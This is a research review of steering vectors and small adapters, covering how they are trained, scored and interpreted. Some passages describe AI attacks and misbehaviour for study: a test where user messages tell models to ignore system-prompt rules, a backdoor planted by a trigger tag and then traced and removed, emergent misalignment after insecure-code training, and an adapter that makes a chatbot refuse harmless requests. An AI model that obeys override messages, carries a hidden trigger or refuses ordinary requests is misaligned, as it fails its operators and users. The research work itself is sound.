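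At test time, the model answers ten general instructions while a method steers it towards the concept. Another language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that talks beautifully about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question gets nothing. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, and only the other five count. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to tune.

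| Method | 2B model, layer 10 | 9B model, layer 20 | Average over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.637 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
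| Vector trained on example answers alone | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

Prompting performed best overall. On the smaller model at layer 10, it scored about the same as LoReFT and not far above the best vector, but it improved greatly on the larger model, while the edits mostly did not.

The bottom four methods are the most informative about expressiveness because at test time they all add one fixed vector multiplied by a strength, so the methods are the same size and can make the same changes. Yet ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, scored more than twice as much as difference in means and about twenty times as much as a vector trained only to make the example answers more likely. ReFT-r1 trains its vector $w$ both to detect the concept, through the product $w \cdot h$, and to produce the concept when added. During training, the amount added depends on how strongly the vector detects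 the concept in the text. A steering vector's low score is therefore often due to how it was found, and only the best score for a class of edits gives any idea of the limit that expressiveness sets.

The sparse autoencoders did badly even though the concepts came from their own labels. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which were generated automatically and tend to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. They therefore also tried choosing features by how well each one separated the example texts. This raised the autoencoders' score on a standard measure of detection (the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it) from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the 0.942 of difference in means. The steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Poor labels therefore explain much of the failure at detection but don't obviously explain the failure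 at steering.

### How much better training helps

Several of the same researchers then looked for a better way to train vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, proposed RePS, which learns from pairs of answers to the same instruction x, one ordinary (y) and one that includes the concept ($y^c$). With the edit switched on, training tries to increase

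$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x),$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The weight β is larger when the unedited model finds the concept answer unlikely, as it would an answer about programming that mentions a bridge. RePS also trains the same vector for the opposite purpose. When the researchers remove the vector's direction from the activations, the ordinary answer should become the more likely one.

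The vectors improved, and at layer 10 of the 2B model a RePS vector scored 0.756, beating the prompt's 0.698. The prompt still scored higher on the larger models, by 1.075 to 0.892 at layer 20 of the 9B model and by 1.547 to 1.269 on Gemma-3 27B, where the test used a set of 100 concepts and longer answers. The new objective contributed little to the vector's score on Gemma-3 27B, since a vector trained in the ordinary way, with the same extensive tuning, scored 1.228.

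More expressive edits did worse than the vector on the larger models, so being able to express a better edit does not guarantee that training will find one. On the model with 27 billion weights, a rank-4 LoRA scored 0.982 and a rank-4 LoReFT 0.436, although both acted at four layers and had far more parameters than the vector. Wu and colleagues think a more thorough search for training settings might have helped. LoReFT also edits only the prompt, so its effect may have faded over this model's answers, which could run to 768 tokens instead of 128.

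Prompting lost its lead over steering when users tried to override it. Wu and colleagues took 20 rules that a program can check and asked the model to avoid the behaviour, while the user's message told it to ignore that request. On the 27B model, suppression scored 0.275 with a system prompt and 0.734 with a RePS vector. A user can tell the model to ignore a prompt, but has no such direct way to cancel a vector. Larger models were more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

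### More specific requests

AxBench treats every concept as one kind of target. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same aim at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest target is to express autonomy, the middle one is to express it by describing self-directed choices, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored". They wrote 72 such targets about personality, sentiment and language, and scored answers much as AxBench does, but from 0 to 4.

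On Gemma-2-9B, difference in means averaged 3.00 at the broadest level across the three domains in Xu and colleagues' table, and 0.09 at the narrowest, about the same as without steering. RePS fell from 3.02 to 1.92, while a plain instruction scored 2.96 and 3.12. (The averages in their text are slightly lower, at 2.94 and 1.72 for RePS, but the pattern is the same.) Steering vectors therefore matched prompts for a broad tone but did much worse for an exact word. Steering scores fell similarly on Qwen and Llama models.

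Vectors probably fail at the narrowest task because the required word must be used once, at a suitable point. Boosting a single word is about the simplest thing a vector can do, but placing it well requires a change that depends on the text so far. A constant shift is the same at every token, so later layers would have to make its effect depend on context. Difference in means also averages over whole answers, in which the required word takes up only a few tokens. RePS uses the same form of edit and still did moderately well, which again suggests that expressiveness accounts for only part of the failure. Xu and colleagues don't claim to have found the best settings for every target, and they tested only single replies.

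### Matching reinforcement learning with vectors

For some tasks, a constant shift works nearly as well as retraining the entire model. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trained vector to the residual stream after every layer and froze all the weights. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding each attempt that gave the correct answer in a marked box, and compared them with a rank-4 LoRA and with full training on the same reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training and testing on the same collection of problems.

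| Model and problems | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
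| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain from full training in every case, and exceeded it in one. After training on the easier GSM8K problems, three of the four models also did better on MATH with vectors than with full training. Sinii and colleagues attribute such cases to the small number of trained parameters, which makes overfitting to the training problems less likely. LoRA was still three points behind full training for the base Llama model on MATH, so their claim that LoRA always closed the gap where the vectors fell short is too strong.

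### Drawing out skills or teaching them

Sinii and colleagues conclude, much as Morris and colleagues did for TinyLoRA, that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning skills the model already has rather than creating new ones. The inference is appealing because a few vectors seem too small to store new mathematical skills.

The argument assumes much of its conclusion. Sinii and colleagues call it a "working assumption" that a steering vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones. For activation scaling, this is nearly true by construction. But a constant vector can point in any direction, including one the model has never used, so the assumption needs separate evidence for vectors.

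The vectors are also not very small. The set for the Llama model takes up 262 kB, more than the plain text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. An argument based on size is much more convincing for TinyLoRA, which uses 26 bytes.

The low starting scores also make the gains hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 0.6% on GSM8K, but an attempt counts as correct only if the answer is in the box, and a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions. Some of the 73-point gain probably comes from the model learning to use the box, which would be a rather trivial kind of elicitation. The instruction-following Llama model is a better test, and its vectors still raised its score from 66.0% to 87.2%.

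Matching full training is also weaker evidence than it seems that a vector can teach a model new skills. If full reinforcement learning on these problems mostly draws out skills the model already has, the vector hasn't been tested on a task that requires new ones.

Other results do fit the idea of elicitation. On the arithmetic tasks in *ReFT*, LoReFT trailed LoRA by 4.3 points on the 7B model but by only 1.5 on the 13B model, as one would expect if small edits depend on what the frozen model can already do. *ReFT* also describes an attempt to imitate a joke chatbot that refuses almost every request. After less than 30 seconds of training on five examples, a rank-4 LoReFT made Llama-2-Chat decline to say whether poodles or doodles are cuter. Llama-2-Chat could already refuse requests, and five examples are too few to teach it much.

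Testing whether an edit teaches a model something new requires a task that the frozen model can't do with any prompt. Such tasks could include recalling facts about a person invented after the model's training, translating a made-up language, or using a code with randomly chosen entries. School mathematics is a poor choice because the training data contain a lot of it.

*ReFT* tests how much text a small edit can make a model recite. The researchers reduced a rank-1 LoReFT to a direction and one fixed value, 4,097 numbers in total for LLaMA-7B, and trained it to make the model recite a given text. They applied the edit at one layer, to the last token of a short prompt. At most of the layers they tried, the model reproduced the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake. It did much worse when they scrambled the order of the words, and it could recite only about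 128 random tokens.

The book was almost certainly in the training data, so the edit mostly elicits text the model had already learned. But the edit must have supplied the 128 random tokens, which hold about 1,900 bits of information that the frozen model didn't have, if the researchers drew them evenly from its 32,000 tokens. In a related test, they trained the edit to make the model answer each numbered prompt with a different random token. A single edit could store about 256 such pairs, with nearly perfect recall at one layer of the 13B model. The edit sets the same fixed value for every prompt, so the later layers must be turning it into 256 different answers, much as the two units did in the toy model.

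Small edits can therefore teach a model a little. The 256 pairs come to about 3,800 bits, roughly 6% of the space the edit takes up at 16 bits per number. *ReFT* didn't tune the training settings for this test, so the true capacity may be higher, but it would have to be far higher to hold a language or a branch of mathematics. A list is also easier to teach than a skill, which has to work on new inputs. A more demanding experiment would train a small edit on an invented rule, such as arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation that the frozen model can't learn from examples in its prompt, and then test it on new problems.

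## What researchers found when they read small trained edits

Storage tests show how much a small edit can add to a model, but not how a trained edit raises the model's score. A few teams have analyzed trained edits to learn how they do this. The simplest edit they studied is a single vector, trained on mathematics problems and added at one layer.

### A last-layer vector and the word "To"

Some of the researchers who had nearly matched full training with one vector per layer then studied what such vectors do. Vectors trained together can come to depend on one another, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) therefore used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time, at every layer of two models in turn. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with sampling rather than greedy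 decoding.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, the last-layer vector alone gives just over half the gain of full training. No later layer processes it, so the logit lens should be a good guide to its effect. The token it matches best is "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for directions at right angles.)

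The vector is the same at every token, but because of the softmax it mostly affects the first word of the answer. Suppose the vector raises the logit of "To" by 2. If the model already gave "To" a probability of 0.2, as it might at the start of an answer, the probability rises to about 0.65. In the middle of an equation, where "To" had a probability of 0.0001, it rises only to about 0.0007. Sinii and colleagues measured these changes on 1,000 problems and found the largest increases for "To" at the first position.

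As a causal check, the researchers removed the vector and put "To" at the end of the prompt, so that the untrained model had to continue from that word. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of what the vector had gained. The test is persuasive because one ordinary word recovered most of the gain from the vector's 3,584 trained numbers. The gain doesn't come only from less random word choice, because greedy decoding takes the untrained model from 14.3 to 24.8 and adding "To" gives another 10 to 11 points.

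The vector is readable, and the last step of its mechanism is now fairly clear. It stands for a word rather than a mathematical concept. Nobody has shown why answers that begin with "To" are more often right. Presumably "To solve this" commits the model to working through the steps, but that part of the mechanism runs through the whole frozen network. About a quarter of the gain is also unexplained.

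The Llama result is less clear. The last-layer vector adds only 3 points, and its best matches, "final" and "Step", have cosine similarities of 0.12 or less. Adding "Step" to the prompt improves this model too. Under greedy decoding, it helps more than the vector, which only raises the score from 21.5 to 21.6. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbs later tokens because it stays active after the first word. Much of its gain under sampling may also have come from making the model's choices less random. The words weren't an accident of the training problems, since vectors trained on a second dataset again favoured "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama.

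### One layer earlier

A vector added at the second-to-last layer passes through one more layer before the output, so the researchers could still follow it, but they had to look inside attention to do so. For each token, an attention head compares a *query* from that token with *keys* from the tokens up to that point. The comparison produces weights that add up to 1 and determine how much the head draws from each token. The head then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' *values*, which hold the information it copies.

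Sinii and colleagues took the trained vector and added it at different points inside the last layer:

- after the whole layer, where the gain fell to about that of the last-layer vector
- between the attention part and the feed-forward part, where it kept over half of its gain
- between those two parts and also into the queries, keys or values of a single head

In Qwen, only one of these single-head additions made up the missing gain, and it was to the head's values. No addition to queries or keys had much effect.

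This result has a neat explanation. If a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens with values 2 and 4, its output is 2.6. Adding 1 to both values raises the output to 3.6, and the increase would be 1 for any other weights that add up to 1. In general, for weights $w_j$, values $v_j$ and a constant s,

$$\sum_j w_j (v_j + s) = \sum_j w_j v_j + s.$$

The head therefore just turns one constant vector into another, whatever the text. This argument leaves out a rescaling step, but if it is right, a vector trained directly between attention and the feed-forward part should do as well as the original. Sinii and colleagues trained one, and it scored 38.8 against the original's 36.9.

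Sinii and colleagues traced the mechanism to the feed-forward part and the output, though not to individual neurons. The vector again promotes "To". It also promotes words for steps in a procedure, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and tokens that start a new line or a comment in Python code. They suggest that the procedural words may keep the model from finishing too early, but they haven't tested this.

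In Llama, no single head accounted for the missing gain. A vector trained at a point after attention scored 19.9, close to the original vector's 20.1, so either the original bypasses attention or several heads together pass on its effect.

The researchers understand the best-performing vectors, those in the middle layers, the least. By the time their effects reach Qwen's output, the shifts from different layers are similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but the last-layer vector's similarity to them is only about 0.21. So "To" does not summarize what the better vectors do. Sinii and colleagues did explain one failure in the middle layers. Vectors at two neighbouring layers scored only about 21, and adding the vector just after the rescaling step at the start of the next layer largely fixed the problem.

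### Moving vectors between related models

If a vector relies on something that a family of models shares, it should also work in a sibling of the model it was trained on. Sinii and colleagues tested this by transferring sets of vectors, one per layer, between models and comparing each set with one trained on the receiving model. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-following version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Most other transfers worked less well but still helped.

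The one negative score, −34%, was a loss of about 1 point. It came when vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were applied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it is a percentage of the recipient's own gain, which was only 3 points.

The Llama transfer result is weaker than it looks. When both models used the same template (the fixed wording around each question), vectors from the base model gave the instruction-following model 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But the instruction-following model scored only 3.3 with that template before any vectors were added. With the template from the main experiments, it scored 11.8 without vectors and 11.7 with the base model's vectors. Some of the transferred gain may have come from handling an awkward prompt better rather than from improved mathematics.

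### How a refusal vector travels through a model

Most steering happens in the middle layers, where an edit can affect the output through many more routes. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced those routes for vectors that make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. They used three instruction-following models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

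The researchers treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge links one component's output to a later component's input. The smallest model has 8,790 edges after the steering layer, and the largest has 195,865. For each edge, the researchers estimate how much switching it from its unsteered to its steered value would shift the output toward the token the steered model predicts. They do this at every position in an answer where the steered and unsteered models predict different next tokens, then average the results.

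They then checked the estimates by running the steered model with steered values on only the highest-ranked edges and every other edge reset. About 10% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The remaining 90% recovered almost nothing, as did random sets twice the size of the top-ranked set. They measured the effect as a difference in logits on text the model had already written, so the same edges wouldn't necessarily produce 85% of refusals in free conversation. Even in the smallest model, 10% of the edges is 900, far too many for a person to follow one by one.

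In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues compared a difference-in-means vector with vectors trained in two ways. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but edges found for one also carried the effect of the others. As with the steering vectors that Stoehr and colleagues refitted, the route an effect takes through the model may be a more stable thing to study than the vector.

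To see what attention contributes, the researchers held parts of the computation at their unsteered values while the model wrote whole answers. The table shows how much the steering success rate fell across three models and both steering directions.

| Part that steering could no longer affect | Average loss, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (queries and keys) | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
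| Attention values, by any route | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| Attention values, directly from the vector | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| Feed-forward parts, directly from the vector | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

As in Sinii and colleagues' Qwen model, steering mostly changes what the attention heads pass on and hardly depends on changing which tokens they attend to. The ranges are wide, though, and Cheng and colleagues say they didn't look closely at how the feed-forward layers process the vector.

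Each attention head turns the steering vector into a constant, which can be easier to interpret than the vector itself. For one trained vector in Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens returned fragments such as "httphttps" and the Italian word for disambiguation. When researchers passed the same vector through one head's value and output matrices, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". But the researchers picked these words out of the top 20, and someone looking for a theme can find one in many lists of that length.

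Setting 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, also left most of its effect intact. In the Llama model, a version with nine non-zero entries out of 3,072 lost about 5% on an unfamiliar benchmark. Storing those nine 16-bit values and their positions takes about 230 bits, close to the 208 bits of TinyLoRA's 13 numbers. The remaining entries overlapped across the three kinds of vector more than expected by chance, which suggests that they matter to the model, but nobody has said what any of them represents.

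Of the three cases in which researchers traced a trained or computed vector, this one goes furthest into the network. It gives good evidence about mechanism, some about meaning, and none about whether someone could predict side effects. It covers only one behaviour, steered at one layer per model.

### From a vector to a map of components

Cheng and colleagues found the important parts by testing them. *Steer2Edit* gets its map of heads and neurons from a formula. For each head or neuron, let W be its output weights, μ its average input and v the steering vector for that place. Its importance is

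$$g = \cos(v,\, W\mu),$$

the cosine similarity between the steering vector and what the component writes on average. The method then strengthens or weakens whatever the component already writes along v, by an amount

$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here ρ limits the overall size of the edit, and α controls how many components it leaves unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets exactly λ = 0.

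The map of λ values shows similarities with the weak ones removed, so it can't show on its own which components cause the behaviour. The researchers also chose separate ρ values for heads and neurons, based on how well the edited model did on the target behaviour. Those choices may partly explain why they report safety in a few heads and reasoning length in many neurons. The complete edits work well, which gives the map some support, but a proper test would compare editing only the highlighted components with editing an equal number of others.

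### Adapters as measuring devices

A rank-1 LoRA adds $a(b \cdot x)$ to the output of each matrix it modifies, so its effect there at a given token depends on the single number $b \cdot x$. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) recorded these numbers to find out what an adapter responds to.

The adapter was trained on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It modifies seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which gives 448 signals at every token. On three benchmarks, the adapter recovered 73%, 86% and 90% of the gain from full training. The 73% comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, where the scores correspond to 7 right answers before training, 15 with the adapter and 18 after full training.

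An adapter of this kind is small only relative to the model. Ward and colleagues put it at under 0.03% of the base model's parameters, which could still be nearly ten million numbers, several hundred thousand times as many as TinyLoRA's 13. A person couldn't read that many numbers but could look through the adapter's 448 signals, a count that depends on how many matrices it modifies and at what rank. A larger edit can therefore be easier to study than a tiny one if it offers better places to measure.

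Rank 1 also matters here because the separate signals of a higher-rank adapter aren't well defined, as *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) points out. At rank 2, someone could replace signals of 3 and 1 with their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and adjust the output vectors to compensate. The adapter would do exactly the same thing, so neither pair is the real one. At rank 1, only the scale and sign of the signal are arbitrary.

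To interpret the signals, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages on which each signal was strongest and used a language model to identify what those passages had in common. One signal responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The language model classified 22% of the signals as cleanly monosemantic, about the same share as for neurons of the unedited model. The signals responded to mathematical symbols, solutions and phrases typical of reasoning more often than the neurons did.

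Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 signals together. It produced about 2,000 usable features, of which the language model rated 62% cleanly monosemantic. Some were very specific, such as one for the formula for a sphere's volume. They could have used an existing autoencoder, but *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) warns that autoencoders trained on the base model may not fully capture what an adapter adds. The drawback is that a reader now has to consider about 2,000 features instead of 448 signals and trust a second trained network.

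The causal checks were much less informative than the labels. Removing the adapter from all the attention matrices lowered the scores but left them above the original model's. Removing it from all the feed-forward matrices lowered the scores severely, one of them to below the original model's. These checks show which half of each layer matters more, but they don't test whether the "Wait" signal is related to waiting.

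Steering along individual directions tested this more directly, but the results were inconclusive. Ward and colleagues had to increase a signal to more than 50 times its normal size to see a noticeable effect, and at that point the model tended to write "Wait" and go back over its work. Part of the difficulty may be that the labels describe only when $b \cdot x$ is large, not what the adapter then writes, which depends on $a$. It is also possible that hundreds of small changes work only in combination. The study gives suggestive evidence of what the signals respond to, but very little evidence of how they improve reasoning.

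### Labels written by language models

The figures of 22% and 62% are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. GPT-5 mini wrote each explanation and graded it in the same reply, against the same 64 passages. According to its instructions, each neuron looks for some particular thing, and features should have a single clear explanation. It could answer that a feature had no such explanation, but a person given those instructions would probably feel some pressure to find one.

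Labeling a signal from only its strongest passages can also mislead. A signal might respond to "Wait" in its top 64 passages and to many different things at half that strength. The label would still look right, even though the weaker activations could account for most of the adapter's effect on ordinary text.

Ward and colleagues say that the categories depend on how the prompt is worded, and they suspect that automatic labels often miss a feature's true role. AxBench similarly found that automatically labelled features were poor detectors of the concepts in their labels.

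Two easy tests would address some of these weaknesses. A second model or a person could use each label to predict where the signal will be strong in new text, which would show whether the label holds outside the passages it was based on. Random directions could also serve as a baseline, since Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which random structure earned high scores. Neither test would show that a signal causes what its label describes.

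### Tracing an adapter without naming its parts

Masiak and colleagues designed an adapter that is easier to break into separate parts. It computes many signals in each matrix, sets the negative ones to zero and keeps only the strongest few at each token, for example 8 of 64. Each remaining signal adds its own vector, so the adapter behaves like a collection of steering vectors, and the input determines which ones are active.

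They tested it on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a special tag added and the answer replaced by a hostile sentence repeated ten times. After training, they ranked the signals by how much each contributed to the hostile answer, then took the smallest group from the top of the ranking that passed two tests. Switching off the group had to stop the hostile answer on every test prompt. Switching off only the rest of the adapter had to leave the hostile answer on about as many prompts as before.

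Removing the groups the researchers found eliminated the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts containing the trigger. When the adapter covered several layers, the model still followed instructions about as well as one that had never had a backdoor. With an ordinary LoRA of the same rank, the groups were up to ten times larger, included half the adapter or more, and were no more specific to the backdoor than random groups of the same size.

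One adapter was much easier to trace than the other, even though adapters of the same rank have about the same number of parameters. The difference came from how the adapters use their parameters. Masiak and colleagues also checked the search by training models in which only certain signals could learn the backdoor from the labelled examples. The search mostly picked signals from that set. However, it is very easy to tell whether a model is repeating one hostile sentence, and it would be much harder to tell whether it is reasoning better.

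### Whether an adapter shows what full training does

Ward and colleagues hope that small adapters can help researchers understand language models more generally. That works only if the adapter learns roughly what full training would have taught the model. Research on *emergent misalignment* gives a reason for caution. In emergent misalignment, a model learns something narrow and harmful, such as writing insecure code, then starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

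*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that low-rank adapters trained on insecure code made a Qwen2.5-32B model broadly misaligned, but full training on the same data did not. The adapters moved the model's activations towards a direction associated with misalignment, while full training moved them away from it, so anyone who had studied the adapter to learn about full training would have got the sign of the shift wrong. The result covers one model and one kind of data, and full training does produce emergent misalignment in other settings.

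Earlier work had also reported sudden changes in adapters as an internal sign of emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models alternately on harmful and harmless data while tracking their behaviour and adapters. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but sudden changes in the adapters didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. The models also seemed to recover quickly when trained on harmless data, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

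## Whether a direction that works shows what the model represents

Studying an adapter to learn about full training is one way of drawing conclusions about a model from an edit. A more common one starts from a steering vector. A researcher adds a vector v, the model's answers become more honest, and the researcher concludes that v is the model's representation of honesty. For any behaviour B, the argument is roughly:

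1. Adding v to the activations produces B.
2. Whatever produces B carries the concept of B.
3. No unrelated direction would produce B.

Therefore v is the model's representation of B.

Steering experiments test the first premise directly, but researchers often take the other two for granted. The second does not hold in general, since the last-layer vector that promotes "To" raises mathematics scores but does not represent anything mathematical. The third matters because the word "the" in the conclusion implies that there is only one such vector. If many unrelated vectors produce B equally well, the success of one is no reason to pick it as the model's own.

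### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) reject the third premise in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect on a model's output, so steering vectors are not *identifiable*, meaning that the observations are compatible with more than one vector.

Their proof uses a matrix J, the Jacobian, which records how fast each logit changes as each entry of the activation vector changes. For a small enough steering strength α, adding αv changes the logits by about αJv. In their simplest example, the activation has three numbers and there are two logits:

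$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector (2, 1, 0) changes the logits by (2, 1), and so does (2, 1, 5), because the third number never reaches the output. The vectors that J turns into zero form its *null space*, which here consists of all multiples of (0, 0, 1). In general, if $Jv_0 = 0$, then for any number β

$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta J v_0 = Jv,$$

so nobody could tell v from $v + \beta v_0$ by looking at the logits.

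The algebra is correct, but the example has to have a null space because it maps three numbers to two. Real models map fewer numbers to more. Venkatesh and Kurapath put the activation vector at 2,000 to 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, and they acknowledge that J could then have full rank, which would leave no null space. They reply that the *effective* rank, which doesn't count directions with very weak effects (for example, those under 1% of the strongest), is much lower.

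A weak direction differs from a null one because a large enough change along it has a noticeable effect. Suppose the third number in the example raised the first logit by 0.01 per unit. Adding 5 to it would raise that logit by a negligible 0.05, but adding 500 would raise it by 5. Many vectors would still have nearly the same effect as (2, 1, 0), but their third numbers could no longer be arbitrarily large.

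Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary across 200 prompts, not the rank of J. They found that about 60 directions account for nearly all the variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose vectors have 2,048, the count was between 116 and 139. They report that the remaining directions make up 86–94% of the space, but their formula gives about 93–99%. The published figures fit a vector of 1,000 numbers, so they look like a slip that understates the paper's case.

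A bigger problem is that the measurement only shows which directions the model's activations normally vary along. Later layers might still respond strongly to a push in an unusual direction. The paper lists this gap between the two null spaces among its limitations. The sample was also small. If the paper used one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could reveal at most 199 directions of variation in any model.

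The null space also changes with the prompt, because J does. A steering vector has to work on many prompts, so a direction counts as invisible here only if it lies in the null space for all of them. At the last layer, for example, many models rescale the activation vector before computing the logits, so its length makes no difference. Suppose this vector is (2, 1) on one prompt and (0, 1) on another. Lengthening either vector is invisible, but the two point in different directions, so no single steering vector is invisible on both prompts.

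Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that only the shared part of the null spaces matters. They argue that different prompts affect the output through the same few dimensions, so collecting more prompts wouldn't help. Their diagram shows every prompt measuring the same 139 dimensions, but they assume this overlap and don't test it. The proof also covers only the next token. Later tokens can attend to the edited activation, so a vector that doesn't change the next-token prediction could still change the rest of the answer.

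### Adding a vector at right angles

The experiments come closer to how people use steering. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and applied it at the model's middle layer. They added a random unit vector $v_\perp$, perpendicular to v, and compared the text the model produced on 100 new prompts when steered with v and with $v + v_\perp$. Separate classifiers scored each text for the trait.

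They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. Across ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 scores from the same source would differ by about that much by chance, so the random additions had no detectable effect on the traits.

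But $v + v_\perp$ still contains all of $v$. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns $v$ by only about 6 degrees if $v$ has length 10, but by 45 degrees if $v$ has length 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't give the lengths of their steering vectors alongside these results, so the perturbation may have been tiny relative to $v$. Even a large perturbation would show only that $v$ still works when a perpendicular vector is added, whereas the third premise is about whether something else could replace $v$.

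In a second test, they scaled $v_\perp$ to the same length as v and measured how far it moved the logits. The table compares the shift from adding v to the unsteered model with the further shift from adding $v_\perp$ as well.

| Trait | Qwen, adding v | Qwen, then adding $v_\perp$ | Llama, adding v | Llama, then adding $v_\perp$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 119.12 | 64.36 |
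| Sentiment | 67.56 | 62.79 | 87.67 | 61.84 |
| Truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 206.04 | 121.33 |
| Politeness | 53.14 | 52.95 | 116.88 | 98.70 |
| Agreeableness | 75.66 | 64.64 | 119.98 | 85.01 |

The perpendicular vectors moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as v did. Vectors in the null space would hardly have moved them, so this is strong evidence against the null-space explanation for perturbations of this size.

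Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further than adding $v_\perp$ to v in all ten cases. But replacing v both removes v and adds another vector. If these two changes are equally large and at right angles, the total is √2 times the size of either, and the ratio between the two tests is 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios for Qwen run from 0.67 to 0.73. So this result is about what one would expect even if there were no null space.

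Their appendix contains a more convincing explanation. They compare v to a steady wind and the effect of $v_\perp$ to turbulence. The steering vector pushes many logits in ways that favour the trait, while a random vector pushes just as many with no coherent overall effect. That would explain why the logits change and the trait scores don't. It is also a weaker claim than the proof makes, because the two vectors now have the same effect on one score rather than on the whole output. The rest of the text might still differ between them.

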